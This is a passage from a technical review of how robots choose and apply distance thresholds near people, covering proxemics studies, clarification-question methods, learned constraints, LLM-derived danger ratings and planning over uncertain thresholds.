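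A sensible distance can become unsafe if the robot's software measures it from different points or at a different moment than the experiment did. In another experiment, Neggers and colleagues found that 80 cm between the centres of the robot and the person left about 36 cm between their edges. If an engineer copies the 36 cm into software that measures between centres, the robot will hit the person, because half the robot's width plus half the person's is about 44 cm. Gao and colleagues recorded distances after their robot had stopped, so a robot that only starts braking at the published distance will end up too close.

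"Close" also depends on the comparison class. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a delivery robot for residential buildings drove down the middle of a corridor and moved aside at a set distance from a person. Participants found 6 m uncomfortably close, and some found 10 m confusing, so the researchers chose 8 m. Six metres is a long way from a parked robot, but these participants were judging a robot that was heading straight for them. A threshold from a study of robots that stop in front of people would be several metres too small for this robot.

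If a threshold uses the wrong unit or frame, a constant number can stand for a changing distance. CORE's pixel buffer, for example, shrinks in metres as the robot approaches. A frame can also leave out direction, as a single radius does when it ignores which way the person is facing. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, researchers had robots pass people on different sides and found that the comfortable area wasn't circular. Neggers and colleagues likewise report that people are less comfortable when a robot passes behind them than when it passes in front or at the side.

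A threshold can use the right quantity, unit and reference point and still be set at the wrong level. For example, the simulated gripper squeezed about four times as hard for "lightly" as for "gently". A test of task success would have missed this, because the gripper completed more tasks with the stronger grip.

Finally, a designer can use a good threshold in a setting it wasn't chosen for. For a robot with its arms down, Gao and colleagues put the limit that suits 80 per cent of people at 0.88 m. They then calculated that if the robot approached to 1.10 m, 22 cm farther away than this limit requires, the predicted chance of the person stopping it would be 35.8 per cent with its arms stretched out, compared with 7.8 per cent with its arms down.

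### Why optimisation exposes the error

A threshold that is slightly too small would matter less if the robot rarely went near it. Suppose the right distance is 0.5 m, but the designer has set the minimum at 0.4 m. If the robot's passing distances are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 m, it comes too close on one pass in ten, by 5 cm on average, but if it always takes the shortest permitted path, it passes 10 cm too close every time.

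The shortest path around a forbidden region follows its edge, like a string pulled tight around a post. Suppose a person stands halfway along a straight 6 m line between the robot's start and its goal. The shortest route is 6.08 m long if the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the person, and 6.05 m if the limit is 0.4 m. Passing 10 cm closer saves only 3 cm. A person steering the robot would hardly notice the difference, but a planner that minimises length will take the shorter route every time.

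Feng and colleagues use a planner of this kind. It finds the shortest path around the same forbidden regions that their filter enforces, so if GPT-4o sets a buffer 10 cm too small, the planned path can run along the misplaced edge. The filter may add some room for the robot's body, but it doesn't correct the buffer. Training has a similar effect when the robot gets more reward for passing closer to people.

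An optimising planner also uses up any allowance for disagreement. In the planning calculation by Gao and colleagues, a robot with its arms out and a goal closer than 1.47 m drives up to 1.47 m and stops. The designer may have meant 20 per cent as the most discomfort to accept, but the planner makes it the usual amount. The 20 per cent also applies to each position separately, so the researchers warn that it doesn't cap the chance of an intervention over the whole approach.

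A consistent error like this is easier to find. If the robot passes at 0.4 m every time, a few measurements against an independent standard will reveal the problem. A tester who watches ten passes by the robot with the evenly spread distances might see only one that is slightly too close.

### How much people differ

If people agreed closely about distance, a designer could measure the right number once. Neggers and colleagues had the humanoid robot Pepper drive past 32 people who were walking along a corridor, with 50 to 130 cm between their centres. The average comfort rating rose from 4.12 out of 7 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. A smooth curve fitted the ratings well:

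comfort = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − e^(−d²/2σ²))

Here d is the passing distance and σ controls how quickly comfort rises. Over the experiment, σ averaged about 39 cm. The curve has no step that could mark where "too near" ends. As an example of an acceptable level, the researchers used a rating of 6, which they say they chose arbitrarily. That rating gives a distance of 80 cm. A rating of 5 would give about 61 cm, and 6.5 would give about 100 cm.

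The order of the passes also affected comfort. In the fitted curves, comfort reached 6 at about 69 cm when the robot passed farther away each time, but at about 90 cm when it passed closer each time. The researchers suggest that people may have compared each pass with the one before.

People also disagreed more about short distances. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.75 points at 50 cm and 0.64 at 110 cm. Part of this difference is because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary. Still, a safety threshold usually has to be set at one of the shorter distances, where people disagree most.

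In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) found even larger differences between people. They had 19 people chat with a 1.87 m tall humanoid robot for three minutes at each of four distances. Average comfort was 8.32 out of 10 at 2 m and 7.64 at 0.5 m, a drop of less than one point, but the highest and lowest ratings at each distance were at least seven points apart. At 0.5 m, individual ratings ranged from 2.83 to 9.83, and someone rated 2 m at only 2.50. The conversations always began at 2 m and moved closer, so growing familiarity may have hidden some of the effect of distance.

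An average can be a poor guide to a limit when people differ widely. In the study by Gao and colleagues, people stopped the robot with outstretched arms at an average distance of about 98 cm, but the distance that suited 80 per cent of them was 147 cm. A designer who used the average as the limit would let the robot come about 49 cm too close to suit that 80 per cent.

Borrowing distances from human manners doesn't solve the problem. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, with the social zone starting at about 1.2 m. *Come Closer* (2023) reports that people kept between 0.23 and 2.08 m from a robot receptionist, which didn't fit Hall's zones. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites an earlier study in which 60 per cent of participants were comfortable with a robot at the social distances people keep from each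 other. Hall's distances may therefore be wrong for many people even if they suit the majority.

One person's threshold can change too. In *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022) had a mobile manufacturing robot approach 72 people. The distance people wanted shrank with experience. Small rooms and a demanding mental task had no direct effect on that distance, but they made people feel more tense and less in control, which led them to want more distance.

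Familiarity doesn't always make people more comfortable, however. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 people met a robot in a hallway, and their comfort ratings didn't rise over five trials. The researchers interpret the fairly stable spread of the ratings as a sign of consistent differences between individuals. That is plausible, but the spread would also be stable if different people felt uneasy in each trial.

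Published distances are a reasonable starting point, but the evidence behind them is narrow. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* gives a typical range of 50 to 100 cm for a small humanoid robot and cites a meta-analysis that found many inconsistencies between studies. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026), in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, reviewed 39 experiments on the distance between people and robots. Thirty took place in laboratories, more than half varied only one factor, and none measured the effect of culture.

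People mean different distances by "too near", so no single number can match everyone's meaning. A single number can still serve as a cautious limit if the robot has plenty of room.

### When the region is too wide

When people disagree about how much distance a robot should keep, choosing the largest distance anyone asks for can leave the robot unable to pass people. A limit of 2.08 m would have satisfied everyone in the receptionist study, but a robot with that limit could never pass anyone in the Pepper experiment's corridor, which was 2.2 m wide. Even if the robot and the person had pressed against opposite walls, their centres would have been only about 1.76 m apart.

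A log will also show no violations if the region is too wide or if the robot never leaves its charger. A violation count therefore means little unless researchers also report how often the robot finished its task.

Feng and colleagues compared their system with a version of the method by Santos and colleagues. With rules such as "avoid rugs", that version ran out of time in 45 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent for their own system, because its forbidden regions were too large. It also broke the rule in 30 per cent of runs, so the large regions didn't make it safer. A forbidden region can cover too much floor around one rug while the software misses another rug altogether.

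Changing the robot's posture can be an alternative to reducing the number. Gao and colleagues gave their simulated planner 17 goals between 0.80 and 1.60 m from a person. The planner could reach only three with the robot's arms stretched out. When it could also change the arm position, it reached ten without exceeding the 20 per cent limit. This was a calculation, and nobody tested how people react when a robot lowers its arms in front of them. But if a limit prevents the task, a designer should check whether the robot can change its posture before letting it come closer.

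Moving away from one hazard can bring a robot closer to another. If a robot passes between a person and an open staircase, every 10 cm it moves away from the person brings it 10 cm closer to the stairs.

### The case for an explicit number

A written threshold can be wrong in many ways, but it is easier to inspect and correct than a distance learned by a trained policy. An engineer would have to measure many passes in different settings to find the distance the policy keeps from people, and correcting it might require new training data. With a written threshold, anyone who reads "buffer: 0.4" can object to it, and changing it to 0.5 takes a few seconds. Feng and colleagues give this kind of transparency as one reason for turning instructions into written specifications.

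Writing a rule as a formula can also reveal faults in its logic. In Huang and colleagues' system, the basic monitor for a stable grasp stays in its "violated" state after the first slip, so it can't record whether the robot recovers its grip or slips again. Because the rule was an explicit formula, the researchers could find this fault and add a condition that resets the monitor once the robot recovers.

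The main objection to a written number is that it can look better founded than it is. The 80 cm in the Pepper study depends on an arbitrary rating, one robot and one speed, but none of this is visible once an engineer has typed "0.80" into a settings file. A report of zero violations then adds to the false confidence.

Correcting the number is enough only when the rule already measures the right thing. A single passing distance can't account for whether the robot is overtaking someone, and a fixed number of pixels corresponds to different clearances at different depths. In those cases the engineer has to change what the rule measures.

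A slightly wrong explicit number is better than an unknown one, provided that someone tests it against an independent standard and records where it came from. For the 0.88 m limit, the note could read "robot's centre to chair's centre, after stopping, arms down, 0.4 m/s, 80 per cent of 41 seated volunteers". An engineer who read it would know not to use the number for a robot with its arms stretched out.

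## Asking, learning and planning for a range of thresholds

A note beside a threshold records where it came from, but the robot still acts on one number. A designer can instead have the robot ask a user for the number, infer it from people's behaviour, or plan for several numbers at once.

### When a question is worth asking

The workshop robot is 0.6 m from a visitor and doesn't know which of the three users gave the rule "don't go near people". Only one of them would call 0.6 m near. Suppose the delay from backing off is a loss of 1 unit and breaking the rule is a loss of 6. A robot that can't ask should back off and lose 1 unit, because staying has an expected loss of 2. If it asks, there is a 2/3 chance that it can stay and a 1/3 chance that it has to back off, so the expected loss falls to 1/3. Asking therefore saves 2/3 of a unit on average, and the robot should ask if interrupting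 someone is a smaller loss than that. In an open hall, where backing off causes no delay, asking has no benefit.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this calculation into a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to each possible question, and estimates how well the assistant would do afterwards. REVOIR asks only if

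value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now

Many other systems ask the question that would reduce their uncertainty most. A robot that can easily pass at 1 m would learn something by asking whether the user's threshold is 0.3 or 0.5 m, but the answer wouldn't change its path. In a test on ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users in these tests, and real people may answer less consistently.

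REVOIR also asks less when the user can easily correct a mistake. That works when a robot puts a cup too close to a laptop, but a correction comes too late if the robot has hit someone. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning models, the models generally asked fewer questions, so a designer can't assume that more reasoning will make a model ask more.

The designer still has to set the costs. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a prompt that lists them for a language model and tells it to choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

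| Action | Clear and permitted | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe or not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is either clear and permitted, or unsafe, and the probability that it is unsafe is p. The average penalty is 20p for executing it, 1 + p for asking and 4(1 − p) for refusing. The robot should execute if p is below about 5 per cent, refuse if p is above 60 per cent, and ask in between. Penalties can also change over time. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot's penalty for interrupting is high just after it has asked something, then falls steadily.

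The table has no column for vague instructions. If the language model classifies "keep the cup away from the laptop" as clear, the robot will keep the cup at whatever distance its software sets.

### Why ambiguity detectors miss vague words

Most systems that ask questions do so to identify which object the user means. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a question generator that picks the visual attribute, such as colour or shape, that best separates the candidate objects. Questions of this kind cannot establish how far a robot should stay from a laptop. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a "vague ask rate" of 85.6 per cent, which is the share of requests with missing information on which the system asked a question. Because the rate measures responses to missing information, it is weak evidence about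 how the system would handle a vague word such as "gently".

Sun and colleagues criticise the KnowNo framework for overlooking vagueness. KnowNo generates several possible actions, discards the unlikely ones, and asks for help if more than one remains. If the only action on the list is "keep the cup away from the laptop", the robot won't ask how far away the cup should be. A designer could prompt it to ask by listing "keep the cup 20 cm away" and "keep the cup 40 cm away" as separate actions.

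A more accurate ambiguity detector wouldn't necessarily help. Ding and colleagues count an instruction as unambiguous if it picks out one object or fixed set of objects and its action has no conflicting interpretations. In a room with one laptop, "keep the cup away from the laptop" would probably pass as "acceptable vagueness". Their definition of ambiguity does include vague descriptions that force a robot into hazardous guesswork, which could cover this instruction when the cup is full. However, their four types of ambiguity concern which object, which attribute, whose viewpoint and which action, so an annotator would have no obvious label for an unclear distance. Their detector classified 66 per cent of the instructions correctly without extra training, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that it can detect a vague distance.

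In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini score each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, references to things that don't exist, and contradictions with the robot's map. Fixed rules then determine whether the robot executes the instruction, asks a question or refuses. For example, the robot asks a question if the ambiguity score is above 0.4, unless another score is high enough for a refusal. The researchers used 206 instructions for a simulated flat to compare this system with two planners that used the same language model without the scores.

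| Result | With risk scores | Planner with map tools | Planner with an object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous instructions | 87.8% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Refused contradictory instructions | 96.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Refused instructions about missing objects | 82.5% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| Planned tasks with several steps correctly | 42.6% | 65.6% | 80.3% |
| Made the right decision overall | 84.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |

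The scores clearly helped with ambiguous and contradictory instructions, but the overall decisions were no better than those of the simplest language-model planner. Sobczak and colleagues attribute the drop in correct plans to the system's caution, but that explains only about half of it. Of the 61 multi-step tasks, the system wrongly asked about or refused 17 and planned another 18 incorrectly.

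The ambiguous instructions in this test were like "Go to the chair" in a flat with several chairs. A plan in this system is a list of objects to visit, so it can't specify how near the robot may come to any of them. The limit of 0.4 for asking is itself a threshold that the researchers chose by hand.

When a rule contains a vague word, the robot has to ask about a specific value, for example by asking "Is this far enough?" while it stands 60 cm away. If the user who gave the rule says yes, the robot can rule out thresholds above 60 cm for that user. Asking catches a limit that is too small for the person who answers, but it doesn't protect the visitor, whom nobody asked, or reveal that the rule measures the wrong quantity.

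### Learning which distance matters

A person can also show the robot what to do instead of answering questions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, on the assumption that people tend to choose paths with a high reward. But many reward functions fit the same path. Someone who guides a robot arm around a laptop may also bring it closer to a person, and the robot can't tell from the path alone which of these the demonstrator intended.

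Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine demonstrations with short instructions such as "Stay away". Their robot arm delivers a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. Nineteen numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. The method has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration swings wide of the laptop, the model expands "Stay away" to "Stay away from the laptop".
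2. Another model, GPT-4o, marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant to the expanded instruction. The prompt also asks it to consider direction. For "Stay close to the table surface", height matters and sideways position doesn't.
3. Software trains a reward function on the demonstrations and adds a penalty if the reward changes when an irrelevant number does.

In simplified form, training minimises

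misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The penalty makes the method more tolerant of marking mistakes. A simpler version deleted the irrelevant numbers and did poorly with GPT-4o's marks, probably because a wrong mark removed information the robot needed.

The researchers gave each simulated user a weight of +1 (stay close), −1 (stay away) or 0 (irrelevant) for four distances and the angle of the mug, which makes 242 possible preferences. They checked how often the learned reward scored the better of two paths higher. Masked IRL did this up to 15 per cent more often than an earlier method that also used language, which needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

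The researchers also tried instructions that left out the object, like "Stay away", or left out the relation, like "Table". The language model recovered the full instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o marked a number as relevant, it was right 53 per cent of the time with the incomplete instructions, 71 per cent with the expanded ones and 79 per cent with instructions that were clear from the start. On preferences the system hadn't trained on, Masked IRL with expanded instructions picked the better path 21.4 per cent more often than the earlier method with incomplete ones.

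For tests with a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by moving the arm by hand. The path that scored highest under Masked IRL's reward was worse than the truly best path, but by 45 per cent less than the earlier method's choice. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes how the arm, after expanding a request to "stay away", carried a cup towards a person while keeping clear of a computer.

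Despite that title, the experiments don't show that Masked IRL recovers a threshold. A weight of −1 on the distance to the laptop means that farther is always better, so the simulated users had no threshold for the method to find, and the comparisons between paths didn't test for one. In the workshop, Masked IRL could infer that "stay away" refers to people and to horizontal distance. This would catch a rule about the wrong object or direction, but it wouldn't determine whether the robot should stop at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 m.

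Other methods try to learn a boundary from demonstrations. If a person never guides the robot closer than 0.8 m to anyone, the boundary could be 0.8 m or anything less. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and infers a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With more demonstrations, the constraint can be looser at the same confidence. Examples of bad behaviour narrow the range from the other end. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations that a user has ranked. If a user ranks passes at 0.8 m as good and passes at 0.6 m as worse, the boundary probably lies between them.

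The learned boundary may also include the distance the robot needs for braking. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover all the states from which a robot can no longer avoid breaking the rule, including those that do not break it yet. Suppose a user's real limit is 0.5 m and the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s². A robot heading straight for a person at 1 m/s has to start braking at 0.7 m, and one moving at 0.25 m/s at about 0.51 m. An engineer who learns 0.7 m from the fast robot and copies it to the slow one will make the slow one stay almost 20 cm farther away than the user wanted. Copying 0.51 m from the slow robot to the fast one would let the fast one come too close.

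### A language model as a noisy sensor

If a language model supplies the number, a designer can ask it many times and keep the spread of answers. In *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning*, Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian (2025) treat the model as a sensor with random errors. For example, they told GPT-4o-mini that "The workzone is very busy today" and collected 16 ratings, from 0 to 1, of how dangerous each type of object was.

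The software then applies the Bayesian bootstrap. It gives the 16 ratings random weights that add up to 1, treats the result as one plausible version of the model's full range of answers, and repeats this 3,000 times. From these versions it calculates the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the ratings above a chosen percentile. The robot's planner adds a cost for being near an object, in proportion to

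conditional value at risk × e^(−distance)

The percentile sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose 12 ratings are 0.5 and four are 0.9, for an average of 0.6. At the 75th percentile, only the four high ratings count, so the result is 0.9. But Amani and colleagues used the 10th percentile, which gives about 0.6, so their published paths depend very little on the highest, most cautious ratings.

The planner responded sensibly to the prompts. When the zone was "very busy", the robot's path was 88 units long and stayed at least 7.5 units from every object. When the zone was "very empty", the path was 71 units long and came within 4.3 units of an object. The prompts didn't have to mention danger. In another scene, the robot kept 5.7 units away when told that the plumbing team had just started work. When told that the team had left, it came within 0.5 units of an object, the same distance as a planner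 that didn't use the ratings. The method sets no minimum distance, so a low rating can remove almost all the clearance.

Amani and Akhavian (2025), in *Digital Twin-Guided Robot Path Planning*, update a rating as each new message arrives. Every object starts with two counts, α = 1 for "dangerous" and β = 1 for "not dangerous". A danger score p from the language model then counts as N imaginary observations:

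new α = α + N × p

new β = β + N × (1 − p)

danger = α / (α + β)

The designer chooses N, which sets how much to trust the model. With N = 5, a first score of 0.8 gives a danger of 5/7, or 0.71. A score of 1 gives 0.86, so one extreme answer can't push the danger to 1.

Danger scores from this method, called Beta-Bernoulli updating, also changed in response to hints. A message that workers had poured cement 40 minutes earlier raised the cement floor's score from 0.21 to 0.71, and the robot went around it. But the welding station scored 0.71 when all the work was complete and only 0.29 with the message about fresh cement, which is hard to justify. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only the names of objects, 100 times each, the danger score for a chair averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For walls, the standard deviation was 0.12.

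A small spread shows that the model's answers are consistent, but a user may still disagree with them. Suppose a model chooses a buffer of 0.4 m in all 16 attempts and the user wants 0.9 m. The bootstrap only reweights the answers it already has, so it will show no uncertainty about 0.4 m. Claude Haiku was this consistent about several words in Tabach's experiment.

Counting repeated answers as new evidence makes this worse. After one score of 0.8 with N = 5, the danger has a standard deviation of 0.16. After ten identical scores, the standard deviation is 0.06, although nobody has learned anything more about the user. Repeated queries can catch an occasional odd answer, and a wide spread is a good reason to ask a person, but they can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

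### Treating the written number as evidence

A designer's own number can be too specific as well. An older idea, inverse reward design, treats what the designer wrote as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that designers choose a reward function because it works well in the places they have in mind. In simplified form:

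P(intended | written, test setting) ∝ P(written | intended, test setting) × P(intended)

The first term on the right is high if the written reward makes the robot behave well, as judged by the intended reward, in the test setting. Two intentions that would lead to the same behaviour there are equally plausible, unless one was more plausible to begin with.

Their example is a robot whose designer thought about grass, dirt and a target, but not about lava. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through lava on a new map. The researchers' robot considered many rewards that would have worked equally well on the original map, some with a heavy penalty for lava, and planned for the worst of them. In simple grid worlds, it reliably avoided the lava. It did less well when it had to rely on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target.

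The same reasoning applies to a distance chosen in one room and used in another. Suppose a designer tests a limit of 0.5 m in a large hall where the robot never has a reason to come within 1.2 m of anyone. Limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m would all have produced the same behaviour, so the test gives no reason to prefer 0.5 m to 0.9 m. If the robot then moves to a corridor where it would have to pass people at 0.6 m, it should wait, take another route or ask.

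The result would be different if the designer had watched the robot pass people at 0.6 m and left the limit alone. Suppose a designer who wanted 0.9 m would do that one time in ten, and a designer who wanted 0.3 or 0.5 m nine times in ten. If all three distances were equally likely before, the probability of 0.9 m falls from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Whoever typed 0.5 m presumably had a reason to prefer it to 0.9 m, so ignoring the written figure completely is probably too sceptical. A designer can instead give 0.5 m a higher probability from the start.

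Inverse reward design can detect when a robot uses a number outside the conditions in which the number was tested, but only if the method has a record of those conditions and the right answer is among its candidates. If every candidate is a distance, the robot can't infer that people care about being approached from behind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions.

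Later work took up that suggestion. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the same assumption but has the designer compare candidate reward functions. For the workshop, it would be useful to compare limits of 0.5 m and 0.9 m at a doorway where the first lets the robot through and the second makes it wait. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously with the remaining candidates, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for the whole path. In the original experiments, taking the worst case separately for each state was much more reliable.

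### Planning for several thresholds at once

A planner can use a whole set of thresholds without first deciding which is right. Let d be the closest that a path comes to a person, T the set of admissible thresholds and δ the largest acceptable chance of breaking the rule. The two main forms are:

- Worst case: d ≥ θ for every θ in T
- Chance-constrained: P(θ > d) ≤ δ

The worst-case form gives the robot the same cautious distance as supervaluation. The chance-constrained form requires a probability for each threshold as well as the set of thresholds.

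Suppose a designer asks 20 people for the greatest distance that still counts as "near". Six say 0.3 m, eight say 0.5 m, five say 0.9 m and one says 3 m. Someone is standing in a workshop, and a robot has three routes to the other side.

| Route | Length | Closest distance to the person | People who would call it near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench aisle | 10 m | 0.4 m | 14 of 20 |
| Main aisle | 12 m | 0.6 m | 6 of 20 |
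| Outer corridor | 18 m | 1.0 m | 1 of 20 |

The price of caution is the number of routes it rules out:

| Requirement | Distance needed | Routes left | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 3.0 m | none | waits |
| δ = 5% | 0.9 m | outer corridor | drives 18 m |
| δ = 30% | 0.5 m | main aisle, outer corridor | drives 12 m |

In the worst-case form, one answer out of 20 stops the robot completely. Without that answer, the robot can move, but its trip is 80 per cent longer than the shortest route. Accepting a 30 per cent chance of breaking the rule shortens the trip by 6 m.

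A δ of 5 per cent here means that the person who said 3 m would find the robot too near on every pass and the other 19 never would, not that everyone would find it too near on one pass in 20. If the robot passes ten people chosen at random, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them has a threshold of 3 m. Twenty answers are also too few to measure a 5 per cent risk, because a sample that small will include none of these people 36 per cent of the time.

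Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, study the same problem for rules of any kind. Their robot learned to set a dinner table from demonstrations. If the teacher always put down the dishes before the cutlery, that could be a rule or a coincidence, so the robot gives each possible rule a probability. They describe four ways to act on these probabilities:

- Follow the most likely rule.
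- Satisfy as many of the possible rules as possible.
- Satisfy rules with the highest total probability.
- Keep the most likely rules until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, and plan for those.

In the workshop, the most likely threshold is 0.5 m, so a robot that follows only the most likely rule can use the main aisle. It takes the outer corridor if it satisfies as many rules as possible, or the rules with the highest total probability. It also takes the outer corridor if it keeps rules up to a total probability of 95 per cent, because this drops only the 3 m threshold. Shah and colleagues regard all four approaches as reasonable in different applications. For a safety rule, following only the most likely threshold is hard to defend, because six of the 20 people would still call the robot near.

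None of these criteria takes into account how bad a breach would be. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes an approach that can. Regret is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the true situation, and the planner chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose coming too near is as bad as driving an extra 10 m.

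| True threshold | Regret, bench aisle | Regret, main aisle | Regret, outer corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 m | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 m | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3.0 m | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Largest | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The planner takes the main aisle. The 3 m threshold no longer stops the robot, because every route breaks it and the planner can only compare the routes' lengths. If the designer treats coming too near as equivalent to driving an extra 50 m, the outer corridor has the smallest maximum regret. The designer then has to choose that penalty instead of a threshold.

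Planning for a range of thresholds protects against a threshold set at the wrong level, as long as the range includes the right one. It doesn't help if the robot measures the wrong thing. For example, all 20 people may have pictured a robot in front of them, while the outer corridor may run behind the person's back.

Asking is especially useful when caution leaves the robot no route. The workshop robot could ask the person in its way, "May I pass one metre from you?" Going by the survey, 19 people in 20 would say yes, and the robot could then take the outer corridor. If the person says no, the robot has a good reason to wait.
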